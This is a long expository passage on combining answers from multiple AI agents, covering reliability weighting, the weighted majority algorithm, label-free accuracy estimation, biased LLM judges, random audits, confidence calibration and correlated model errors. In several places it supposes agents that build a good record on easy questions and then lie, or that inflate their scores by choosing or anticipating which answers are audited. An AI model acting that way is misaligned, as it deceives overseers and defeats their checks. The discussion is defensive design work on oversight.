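Votes also leave out the agents' reasons. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the step where agents' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the evidence on each side. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on one set of maths problems and 82% on another. The models were small, and a reader can check each step of these problems, which is harder to do with a lease.

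### When equal weights do better

Estimated weights can perform worse than equal weights. Economists who combine forecasts have found this so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, concludes that a simple average often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. The main explanation is estimation error. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Smith and Wallis showed that an estimated weight can be further from the best weight than an equal weight is, and Elliott showed that the best weights often improve on equal weights by too little to make up for such errors.

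Weights estimated from short records can make a vote less accurate than equal weights would. In one example, three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, and the coordinator has five marked answers from each. With equal weights, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the coordinator instead sets the weights from Beta estimates of each agent's accuracy, starting from a uniform prior, chance differences in the records let one agent outweigh the other two about half the time. The coordinator also counts an agent with two right answers out of five as evidence against whatever that agent says. The weighted vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

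The problem is mostly the prior, which assumes that reliabilities range from 0 to 100%. With the stronger prior based on experience of similar agents (*a* = 7, *b* = 3), the weighted vote is right about 77% of the time. A prior that pulls estimates from short records towards a realistic average keeps the weights nearly equal until the records are long enough to tell the agents apart.

Equal weights do badly when agents differ in accuracy. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 79% of the time, 11 points below the best agent alone. How much the agents differ probably explains much of the mixed evidence on weighting language models. The judges in Li's test varied widely, and weighting them helped. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their error rates all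 fell between 28% and 36%. Weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights based on the full set of correlations between judges. These helped on one benchmark and did worse than a plain majority on another, which is unsurprising because they depend on 36 estimated correlations.

### Weights with a guarantee

Every method above assumes that an agent's past errors are representative of its future ones. An agent could deliberately break this assumption by answering easy questions well to build a good record, then lying when it matters. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) introduced a method from computer science with a guarantee that holds however the agents behave.

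Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and the coordinator gives the answer with more total weight behind it. When the truth comes out, the coordinator halves the weight of every agent that was wrong. Each time the coordinator itself errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After *M* mistakes by the coordinator, the total weight of *n* agents is at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. An agent that has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and this can't exceed the total. Rearranging gives

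$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

If the best of four agents makes 10 errors in 100 questions, the coordinator makes at most 28, even if the other three copy each other or lie.

Twenty-eight errors is far more than 10, and changing the penalty can't bring the factor below two. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains that, against any fixed rule, an adversary can make the coordinator wrong every time while each agent is wrong only half the time. The coordinator can avoid this by choosing an agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and giving that agent's answer. With *N* agents and *T* questions, it then makes, on average, at most about √(½*T* ln *N*) more errors than the best agent, if it sets the penalty to suit *T*. For four agents, that is 26 extra errors in 1,000 questions but 4 in 20, so the guarantee is of little use until the record is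 long.

By the lawyers' marks, D made two errors and gets a weight of 1/4, while A, B and C made eight errors each and get 1/256 each. D therefore outweighs the three together by 21 to 1, but this ratio is not the odds that D is right. The weights depend on the number of errors, so a lead grows with every question, whereas a log-odds weight stabilizes as the estimate of *p* does. The vote therefore ends up following the best agent so far. This can be a poor outcome, because three independent agents who are each right 70% of the time would do better by equal majority vote than by following one of them. The guarantee is only that the vote will keep up with the best single agent.

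A change in which agent is best also causes a problem, because an agent that has made many errors needs a long time to regain influence. The fixed-share method, which *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) credits to Herbster and Warmuth, redistributes a small part of the total weight among all the agents after each question. The coordinator can then perform nearly as well as the best sequence of agents, provided the best agent doesn't change too often.

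For ordinary agents inside one company, log-odds weights with a realistic prior make better use of marked answers than multiplicative weights do, and they also give a probability that an answer is correct. Multiplicative weights are safer when an agent from another company might be manipulating its record. Both methods need someone to mark the answers, though comparing the agents' answers with one another can sometimes show which agents are reliable without any marks.

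## Learning reliability without an answer key

D's answer outweighs the others' because the company's lawyers marked 20 earlier answers from each agent. Most coordinators have no such marks, and many never learn which answers were right. A coordinator without an answer key can wait for outcomes, check a sample of answers, compare the agents' answers with one another or with its own beliefs, or ask another language model to judge.

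### Waiting for outcomes

The simplest substitute for an answer key is to wait for the outcome and compare it with what the source reported. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this outcome-based updating and gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability becomes clear once we can compare its results with who turned out to be pregnant.

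Often, only some of the answers can be checked against an outcome. If the company leaves the warehouse because an agent said yes and the landlord demands a penalty, everyone learns that the answer was wrong. If the company stays because an agent said no, it may never find out that it could have left without a penalty, so an agent that said no to every lease could go for years without a recorded error.

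Whoever supplies the outcome can also be wrong. If the lawyers mark 95% of answers correctly and their mistakes are unrelated to the agents', an agent that is right 90% of the time will score 86%, and one that is right 70% of the time will score 68%. The agents keep the same ranking, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18. Walter and Irwig warn of this in medicine, where assuming that a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates that researchers estimate for everyone else.

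### How agreement can reveal accuracy

A coordinator can sometimes work out how accurate its agents are without knowing any of the correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when nobody knows the true entries.

The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions for which the two answers are equally likely. Suppose two agents are right with probabilities *p* and *q* and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

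$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad 2a-1 = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. A rate of 74% fits agents that are right 90% and 80% of the time, but also agents that are right 100% and 74% of the time. A third agent settles it. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of 2*a* − 1 are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve agent 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only agent 1's accuracy:

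$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64, \quad\text{so}\quad p_1 = 0.9.$$

The same calculation gives 0.8 for agent 2 and 0.7 for agent 3.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that this works whenever at least three informants do better or worse than guessing and the informants are better than guessing on average. The second condition matters because agents that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as those in the example. If most agents miss the amendments, agreement will make the agents that miss them look reliable.

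The questions also need to be balanced, or the coordinator has to correct for the imbalance. Two agents that say yes to every lease always agree, whatever the leases say. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, solve this by using the covariance of the agents' answers, which is zero for an agent that never varies. They show that for each pair it equals

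$$(2\pi_1-1)(2\pi_2-1)(1-b^2),$$

where π is an agent's average accuracy over the yes cases and the no cases, and *b* is the difference between the shares of yes and no cases. If four leases in five allow a free exit, *b* is 0.6. A coordinator that ignored the last factor would then rate a 90% agent at 82%. But the factor is the same for every pair, so the ranking of the agents is still correct.

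Dawid and Skene's own method handles more than two possible answers and lets each informant have a different error rate for each true answer. It usually starts by treating the majority's answers as correct. It then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each informant's error rates against the current answers.
2. Use those error rates to work out how probable each possible answer is for every question.

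Each round makes the observed answers more probable under the model, until the estimates settle. Parisi and colleagues warn that the estimates can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal, especially if the majority vote was a poor starting point.

Estimating reliability without an answer key takes many questions. With 100 questions, the estimate for the 90%-accurate agent in the example has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points if someone had marked those 100 answers. Weak agents are even harder to assess, because two independent agents that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of questions, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from coin tosses.

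Logical connections between questions provide more information. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined agreement with logical constraints, such as a rule that two categories can't both apply. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on four datasets. If an agent reports that a lease ends in 2027 and also that it runs until 2030, at least one answer is wrong. Contradictions between agents can also expose a liar, as in an Anthropic experiment where scouts gave overlapping reports.

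### When agents share errors

The method fails badly if agents copy each other. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and the other two are identical copies that are right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the best agent on 66% of questions. The formula gives

$$(2p_{\text{best}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{1} = 0.1024, \qquad (2p_{\text{copy}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 1}{0.32} = 1.$$

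It rates the copies as perfect and the best agent as right 66% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method reaches the same result if it starts from the majority vote. The copies always form the majority, so the first round finds no errors in their answers, and later rounds don't change that.

Partial dependence can be almost as bad. Suppose A, B and C are right 60% of the time with errors correlated at 0.5, and D is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. A and B agree on 76% of questions, while each agrees with D on 58%. The formula then gives accuracies of 86% for A, B and C and 61% for D, nearly the reverse of the true values.

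The coordinator couldn't tell from the four agents' agreement rates that anything was wrong, because the rates fit the formula perfectly. Adding another independent agent, F, that is as accurate as D would reveal a problem. D's accuracy would come out as 61% when calculated with A and B, but as 90% with A and F. The agreement rates still wouldn't show which figure was right, because they would fit equally well if A, B and C were independent and 86% accurate, and D and F were 61% accurate and shared most of their errors. To decide between these explanations, the coordinator needs other information, such as which agents run on the same model or read the same summary.

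Parisi and colleagues studied a related case, in which a hidden "cartel" of informants pushes a false answer. Their method withstood a cartel better than majority voting did when the cartel was small, a condition that three agents out of four would not meet.

Shared errors are common among language models. In Kohli's test, all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so an estimate based on agreement would count them all as correct. Dawid–Skene estimation and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges.

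### Trusting sources that agree with you

If a coordinator already has beliefs about a subject, it can compare each report with them. Von Sydow and colleagues call this belief-based updating. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you should become very slightly more inclined to believe it and trust that person much less.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave a Bayesian account of this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose it says yes to a claim *H*, and *r* is the listener's prior probability that the source is reliable. If random answers are equally likely to be yes or no, then

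$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{P(H)\,r}{P(H)\,r + (1-r)/2}.$$

Suppose the coordinator is 80% sure that the lease allows a free exit and 50% sure that a new agent is reliable. If the agent says the lease allows a free exit, the coordinator's trust in the agent rises to 62%. If the agent says it doesn't, that trust falls to 29%, and the coordinator's belief in a free exit falls to 57%.

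This is reasonable for a single report. A reliable source is less likely than a random one to say something improbable, so an improbable report is evidence against its source. The same model explains why agreement between new agents is reassuring. Suppose the coordinator starts with 50% trust in each of two independent new agents and 50% belief in a claim. If both agents say the claim is true, its trust in each rises to 60% and its belief in the claim rises to 90%.

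When a coordinator uses its updated belief to judge an agent's next report, its conclusion can depend on the order of the reports. Suppose an agent sends six reports on the same lease, three yeses and then three noes, and the coordinator starts out 50% sure that the answer is yes and 50% sure that the agent is reliable. After the three yeses, it is 97% sure of yes and 73% sure that the agent is reliable. The first no lowers its trust in the agent to 13%, so the later noes have little effect, and it ends up 80% sure of yes. If the same reports arrive in the opposite order, it ends up 80% sure of no. A coordinator that considered all six together would see that the agent had contradicted itself and would stay 50% sure of yes.

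In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) tested how much this matters by simulating listeners that received ten reports on one claim from a single source. One listener used a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and another used a model by Erik Olsson in which a source can have any reliability from 0 to 100%. A third kept its trust fixed at about 66%. Merdes and colleagues varied the source's true reliability and how often the claim was true, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

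When the listeners began with no opinion about the claim, the two that updated their trust were about as accurate as the one that didn't. None of the three coped with a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but a listener that begins with some trust in it soon believes its false reports. The listener then takes each further false report as evidence that the source is reliable.

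Knowing how often claims of this kind were true helped listeners only in some cases. With that knowledge, Olsson's model did noticeably better when sources were usually wrong. But when sources were reliable and claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, it did worse than fixed trust, because prior expectations almost entirely outweighed the reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can determine a source's reliability from nothing.

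Communication can also make majority votes among such listeners less accurate. In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well* (Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes, 2018), simulated agents received evidence from the world and exchanged opinions. Communication made individuals more accurate but their votes less independent. When the evidence was only 55% reliable, the majority vote in the largest groups was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than among agents that didn't communicate. Updating trust made virtually no difference. Von Sydow and colleagues later found that updating trust moved agents towards the truth faster at first, but some groups split into lasting camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

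These simulations are harsh tests because each concerns a single claim, while a coordinator hears from its agents on many. A coordinator can also avoid the order effect by keeping every report and recomputing everything from the start. Merdes and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people, but software can do it easily. Recomputing can't fix an error that the coordinator shares with its agents. If the coordinator runs on the same model as A, B and C, it will tend to find their mistakes plausible.

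*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a history of quiz rounds played with other agents. It set each agent's "trust level" by how often its past answers had matched the model's own, whether or not those answers were right. If a model is right 60% of the time, a perfect agent can match it on at most 60% of questions, while an identical copy matches it on all of them, so a model that relied on this measure would prefer the copy to the perfect agent.

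### A language model as judge

A coordinator can instead ask another language model to mark the answers. This is cheap and fast, but the judge often makes different mistakes with different agents, which can make it rank them incorrectly. If it made the same mistakes with all of them, the ranking would still be correct.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of agents that carried out tasks on websites, in which experts marked whether each task had succeeded. Three judge models recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but these judges would still give too low a score to an agent that tends to produce long runs.

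Suppose a judge passes 85% of correct short answers, 40% of correct long ones, and 10% of wrong answers of either length. Agent A is right 60% of the time and writes short answers, so the judge passes 55% of them. Agent D is right 90% of the time, but its answers are long because it quotes every amendment, so the judge passes only 37% of them.

Asking the judge repeatedly can make this worse. If its verdicts on the same answer vary independently, taking the majority of eleven verdicts will identify nearly all of A's correct answers but only 25% of D's. For the same reason, an agent that gives the same answer every time the coordinator asks may be consistently wrong.

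Judges may also favour particular agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient towards failures by a Claude agent, and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o. But GPT-5 mini, which also comes from OpenAI, was biased against GPT-4o, so judges don't always favour models from their own company. Combining four judges helped because their biases partly cancelled out, but a coordinator can't count on that. Some systems that track agents' reliability, such as the one in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), use a judge model to score agents' contributions, so the same biases can affect their scores.

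### How many audits are enough?

The remaining substitute for an answer key is to have a qualified person check a random sample of answers. This costs more per answer than the other methods, but it doesn't depend on agents erring independently or on a judge being fair. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, increasing the dependence between three judges raised the average error of estimates based on their agreement from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When people audited a random 10% of cases, the error stayed at or below 1 point.

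The coordinator needs more audits to detect smaller differences in reliability. Suppose an agent is right either 90% or 70% of the time. With 41 audits, the coordinator can accept it as a 90% agent if at least 34 answers are right. A 90% agent will fail this test 4.8% of the time, and a 70% agent will pass it 4.6% of the time. Telling 90% from 80% with similar error rates takes about 130 audits.

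Comparing two agents takes fewer audits. If one agent is right 90% of the time, the other is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then auditing 20 answers from each is usually enough to tell which is better. The better agent scores higher 93% of the time, the two tie 4% of the time, and the worse agent scores higher 3% of the time.

The coordinator can also save audits by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If it starts with even odds that the agent is the 90% kind rather than the 70% kind, each correct answer multiplies those odds by 9/7 and each error divides them by 3. If it stops when the odds reach 20 to 1 either way, it needs about 25 audits on average for a 90% agent and about 20 for a 70% agent. The chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most 5%, however often the coordinator checks the results.

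Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of audits and recalculated a standard 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of the streams, but were wider.

### Who should choose the audited answers?

The coordinator, or someone else with no stake in the result, should choose which answers to audit, drawing them at random after all the answers are in. Suppose an agent is right on 90% of simple clauses and 50% of amendments, and half its questions are of each kind. Its true accuracy is 70%, but if it can submit only its answers about simple clauses for audit, it will appear to be 90% accurate. It could also inflate its score if it knew in advance which answers the lawyers would check, by taking more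 care over those.

A coordinator that audits only the answers it finds surprising will also miss the errors it shares with the agents. Auditing only disagreements between agents would have missed the 29 questions on which Kohli's nine models all gave the same wrong answer.

The coordinator can choose answers at random and still check important ones more often, if it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are high-stakes. The coordinator audits half of the high-stakes answers and 5% of the rest, or 95 in all, and finds ten errors in the high-stakes answers and two in the others. Each high-stakes error counts as two and each ordinary error as twenty, so the agent made an estimated 60 errors, a rate of 6%. Without weighting, the estimated rate would be 12 errors in 95 audits, or about 13%.

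Audits can also correct a judge model. The judge marks every answer, the lawyers mark a random sample, and the coordinator adds the average difference between the lawyers' marks and the judge's on that sample to the judge's overall score. If the judge passes 37% of D's answers and the lawyers' marks average 53 points higher on the sample, D's corrected score is 90%. Ameur and colleagues tested a more refined version on four simulated agents. Correcting the judge with a single set of error rates for all agents never produced the right ranking in 250 runs, while random audits kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points.

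A good judge reduces the number of audits needed. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and the judge disagrees with the lawyers on 5% of its answers, passing wrong answers as often as it fails right ones. The coordinator then gets the same precision with about 44% fewer audits. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it assesses can't cut the number of expert marks needed by more than half.

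The coordinator also learns less from ten questions about one lease than from ten questions about different leases, because one missing amendment could make all ten answers wrong. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. In 18.8% of simulations, they wrongly concluded that some systems were better than others when they treated the tasks as independent. This fell to 3.5% when they grouped the tasks by project. The lawyers should therefore spread their audits over as many leases as they can.

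## How far the cues can be relied on among AI agents

Most of the evidence about past accuracy, confidence and agreement comes from people judging other people. The argument for using the same cues on AI agents depends on three premises:

1. An agent stays much the same from one question to the next, so its track record predicts its next answer.
2. An agent loses something by claiming too much, so its confidence is a guide to its accuracy.
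3. Agents make their mistakes separately, so several of them seldom give the same wrong answer.

People meet these conditions only roughly. Witnesses are less reliable on some days than others, some people bluff, and experts who trained together tend to miss the same things. A cue can also be informative when the condition behind it isn't met. Nothing happens to a thermometer that gives a wrong reading, but people rely on it because somebody has tested it. How far the cues can be relied on among AI agents therefore depends on how badly the agents violate each condition and whether testing can make up for that.

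### Is it still the same agent?

The name "D" refers to a particular version of a language model, together with its prompt, its tools and the text in its context. The developer can change any of these at any time and keep the name. A track record therefore belongs to one configuration and may be a poor guide to the next.

Small changes in working conditions can greatly affect the accuracy of the same model. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of a small model on maths problems with unusually large numbers. By the third round, copies of Ministral-3-8B that had reviewed only their own earlier work were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% for copies that had also read the other nine's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, teams whose members read each other's answers were right 40.7% of the time with a limit of 350 tokens (words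 or parts of words) per answer, and 62.0% with a limit of 1,024. At the lower limit, 82% of the final answers broke off before reaching a conclusion.

The effect of a new prompt is also hard to predict. Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single copy of each model to work carefully and check its work, and gave it more room to do so. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from 25.6% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 24.7% to 18.7% for Ministral. An update that looks like an improvement can therefore make an agent less accurate than its past record.

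Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models read news articles and decide the outcomes of 1,189 events that people had bet on. The majority answer was right for 91% of the sports events but only 58% of the events involving companies.

The form of the question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but its written answers scored only 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly measures how well the facts match an expert's answer.

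The models' ranking was much more stable. Models that did well on multiple choice also tended to do well on written answers (rank correlation 0.94), and the ranking was similar across most areas of law. A track record therefore seems to be a better guide to which agent is more accurate than to how accurate each one will be. That is enough for picking one agent, but a log-odds weight depends on the agent's actual accuracy. If D's 90% came from multiple-choice questions and D gets only 60% of written answers right, its weight for written answers should be 0.41 instead of 2.20.

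### What testing can do

A company can test agents as often as it likes, which gives them a large advantage over people. Li and Hai had each of their 28 models judge 1,557 items four times. If an agent is right 90% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 1,000 marked answers has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 7 points from D's twenty answers. A company can also use one record for every copy of an agent that runs with the same configuration.

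When an agent's configuration changes, the company can ask the new version the old questions. Unlike a person, an agent without access to its earlier work won't remember them. Retesting only works if the log shows which model version, prompt and tools produced each answer.

Test scores can be too high if a model saw the answers during training, which is why Kota used only markets that closed after the start of May 2025. Scores can also be too low. Manrique and colleagues gave the models no internet access or documents, and some of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution the models had not seen. A legal agent with the right files might answer those easily. Past accuracy is still the easiest of the three cues to carry over to AI agents, as long as the test resembles the job and someone repeats it after each change.

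### Confidence that costs nothing

A confident error can damage a person's reputation, but an AI agent has a reputation only if someone records its claims and acts on the record. Even then, an agent that starts each task without memory can't learn that it has lost its reputation.

Bertalanič and Fortuna asked every copy to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The debating copies of Ministral got 14.4% of the maths problems right, but their average confidence was 98.1. The copies that worked alone were right more than twice as often, with almost the same average confidence (97.9). In every condition measured, average confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 31 points.

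Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct, as with the agent that is right 60% of the time when it says 95%. But the models were also nearly as confident when wrong as when right, which is a bigger problem. The table shows how many points higher their average confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones.

| Model | Maths, working alone | Maths, debating | Multiple choice, working alone | Multiple choice, debating |
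|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Debate narrowed the difference for every model on both tasks, but the difference was small from the start. Before the copies had read each other's answers, between 79% and 96% of them, depending on the model, gave a confidence of exactly 100. Correcting these figures would still give nearly every answer the same confidence, so it can't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

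These results come from small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Kota's models were mostly larger, and their confidence was more useful. When all three gave the same answer, it was right 97.9% of the time if their average confidence was in the upper half and 75.4% if it was in the lower half. When they disagreed, the majority was right about 57% of the time whether their confidence was high or low. A coordinator therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's confidence is useful or worthless, but can check by comparing the agent's confidence on right and wrong answers.

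### Giving overconfidence a cost

Developers can add the missing penalty during training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give a confidence score with each answer. Apart from scaling, the reward for the score was

$$z \ln w + (1-z)\ln(1-w),$$

where *w* is the stated confidence as a probability and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims 99%, its average reward is −1.85, because it is wrong 40% of the time and loses 4.6 for each of those errors. If it claims 60%, its average reward is −0.67, and no other claim does better. Under this rule, honesty pays even for a model that cares nothing about its reputation.

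Zhu and colleagues also rewarded the models for reaching the right answer after seeing the other agents' answers and confidence. They compared these models with ones trained to combine answers without the confidence reward. The confidence-trained models did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, and their average gain over all 16 was 1.6 percentage points. The method also worked on questions unlike those in training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it beat a simple majority vote by 1.5 points with Qwen and 6.2 points with Llama.

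Correcting a model's confidence before other agents see it takes fewer resources than changing the model. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) did this in debates between GPT-4o-mini and either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. In the debates with Llama, accuracy on a broad set of exam questions was 78.3% when the agents didn't share their confidence and 83.3% when they did.

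But Llama alone scored 82.0%, so most of that gain only recovered accuracy that the debate had lost. Part of the gain may come from a better tie-breaker, because Lin and Hooi settled remaining disagreements by the higher confidence when there were confidence scores and at random when there weren't. The tie-breaker can't explain the whole gain, because each model's own final answers also became more accurate.

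Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, corrected two agents' confidence scores and combined them into one score for the pair's answer. They tested 30 pairings of open models on five benchmarks. Their main method was better than a single model or an ordinary debate at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This was true both for the models' stated confidence and for confidence calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their own words.

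Using the calculated confidence reduced the average squared error of the reported probability on yes-or-no reading questions from 0.154 for a single model to 0.132. But calibration can't add information that the original confidence lacks. On hate-speech detection, a single model's error was still 0.246 after correction, close to the 0.25 it would get by reporting 50% every time.

All of these methods need answers that have been marked for correctness. They replace the social penalty for overclaiming with a check of the answers, so an agent's confidence is only as reliable as the marking.

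### How often models make the same mistakes

Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject items in fact checking, maths, code review and a test of common misconceptions. Twenty were open models from ten families, with up to 35 billion parameters. The other eight came from different companies and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the main test, all of them answered without reasoning first.

To measure shared errors, Li and Hai treat each model's judgement of an item as a mixture of a part that all the models share, *W*, and a part of its own, ε:

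$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i .$$

A model approves the item when *Z* falls below a cut-off set by how often that model approves such items. The share of the common part, ρ, is called the latent correlation. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if the common part alone determines *Z*.

Open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on items they should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected. Latent correlation is higher than the error correlation used in the formula for the effective number of agents. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. When one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

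Shared errors limit what a large group can achieve. If every model is right with probability *p*, the accuracy of the majority approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the group grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 80% and ρ at 0.6, that is 86%, however many models vote. Enlarging real committees had similarly modest effects. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the average loss by 11% to 21% on three of the tasks and slightly increased it in maths, where many of the small models were close to guessing.

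Manrique and colleagues found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Part of the agreement comes from the format, because exam writers try to make wrong options attractive, and such options can mislead people in the same way.

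A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. The vote included some weak models, but it did badly mainly because the models tended to err together. If the 15 had erred independently with the same individual accuracies, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that, on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. They conclude that the group "knows" the answer but no unsupervised method can recover it. The figure doesn't support this conclusion, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The study also tested only a plain majority vote, and a weighted vote might have done better.

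Kota's three models were Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek V3 and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. Each was right 81% to 82% of the time, and their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

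Some of these errors occurred because every model received the same articles. For one question about who had hosted a television show, none of the ten articles mentioned the right person, and all three models answered no. Separate searches might have prevented that. Other errors occurred because the models interpreted the evidence in the same way. They had figures suggesting that a budget bill would cut health spending by more than $800 billion, but all three answered no because no article explicitly stated that the bill had become law. Separate searches would help only if one of them found such an article.

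### Does mixing model families restore independence?

Using different models is much better than using copies of one model. When Li and Hai ran one model several times on the same items, the median latent correlation between runs was 1.00, and taking the majority answer of three runs reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. This consistency makes a single agent's track record more dependable, but it also means that agreement between copies is almost no evidence that their answer is right.

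Choosing those models from different families seems to add little. On items the models should have rejected, the average latent correlation was 0.48 for pairs from the same family and 0.60 for pairs from different families. The same-family pairs differed in size and ability, which may explain their lower correlation. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found a difference of −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.06. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and they make a large benefit from mixing families unlikely.

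Manrique and colleagues similarly found that models grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence, because they counted all matching answers, including correct ones. Two models that are right nearly 90% of the time will match on most questions even if their errors are independent.

The strongest models may share more of their errors. Among Li and Hai's eight company models, the latent correlation was 0.78 on misconceptions and 0.90 in fact checking. But these figures come from only ten and three pairs of models, respectively, because the method can't measure models that almost never err. Newer models have since replaced those eight and may behave differently.

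Letting models reason before they answer may help. Li and Hai compared the same pairs among eleven open models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning lowered the latent correlation by 0.19 in fact checking and 0.11 on misconceptions. The change was too uncertain to judge in maths and code review, and for the company models.

### What agreement is still worth

Agreement between different models is still useful evidence, though much weaker than it would be if the models were independent. Three independent models that are each right 82% of the time would agree on 56% of yes-or-no questions, and 99% of those shared answers would be right. Kota's models agreed on 82% of the questions and were right on 88% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time, compared with 82% for independent models. A split is therefore a good reason to send a question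 to a person, as Kota proposes.

Li and Hai show that complete agreement can be weaker evidence than near agreement. In their example, nine models judge proposals, and their errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Nine approvals are then less convincing than eight, because a shared cause is more likely to have misled the models when all nine approve than when one dissents.

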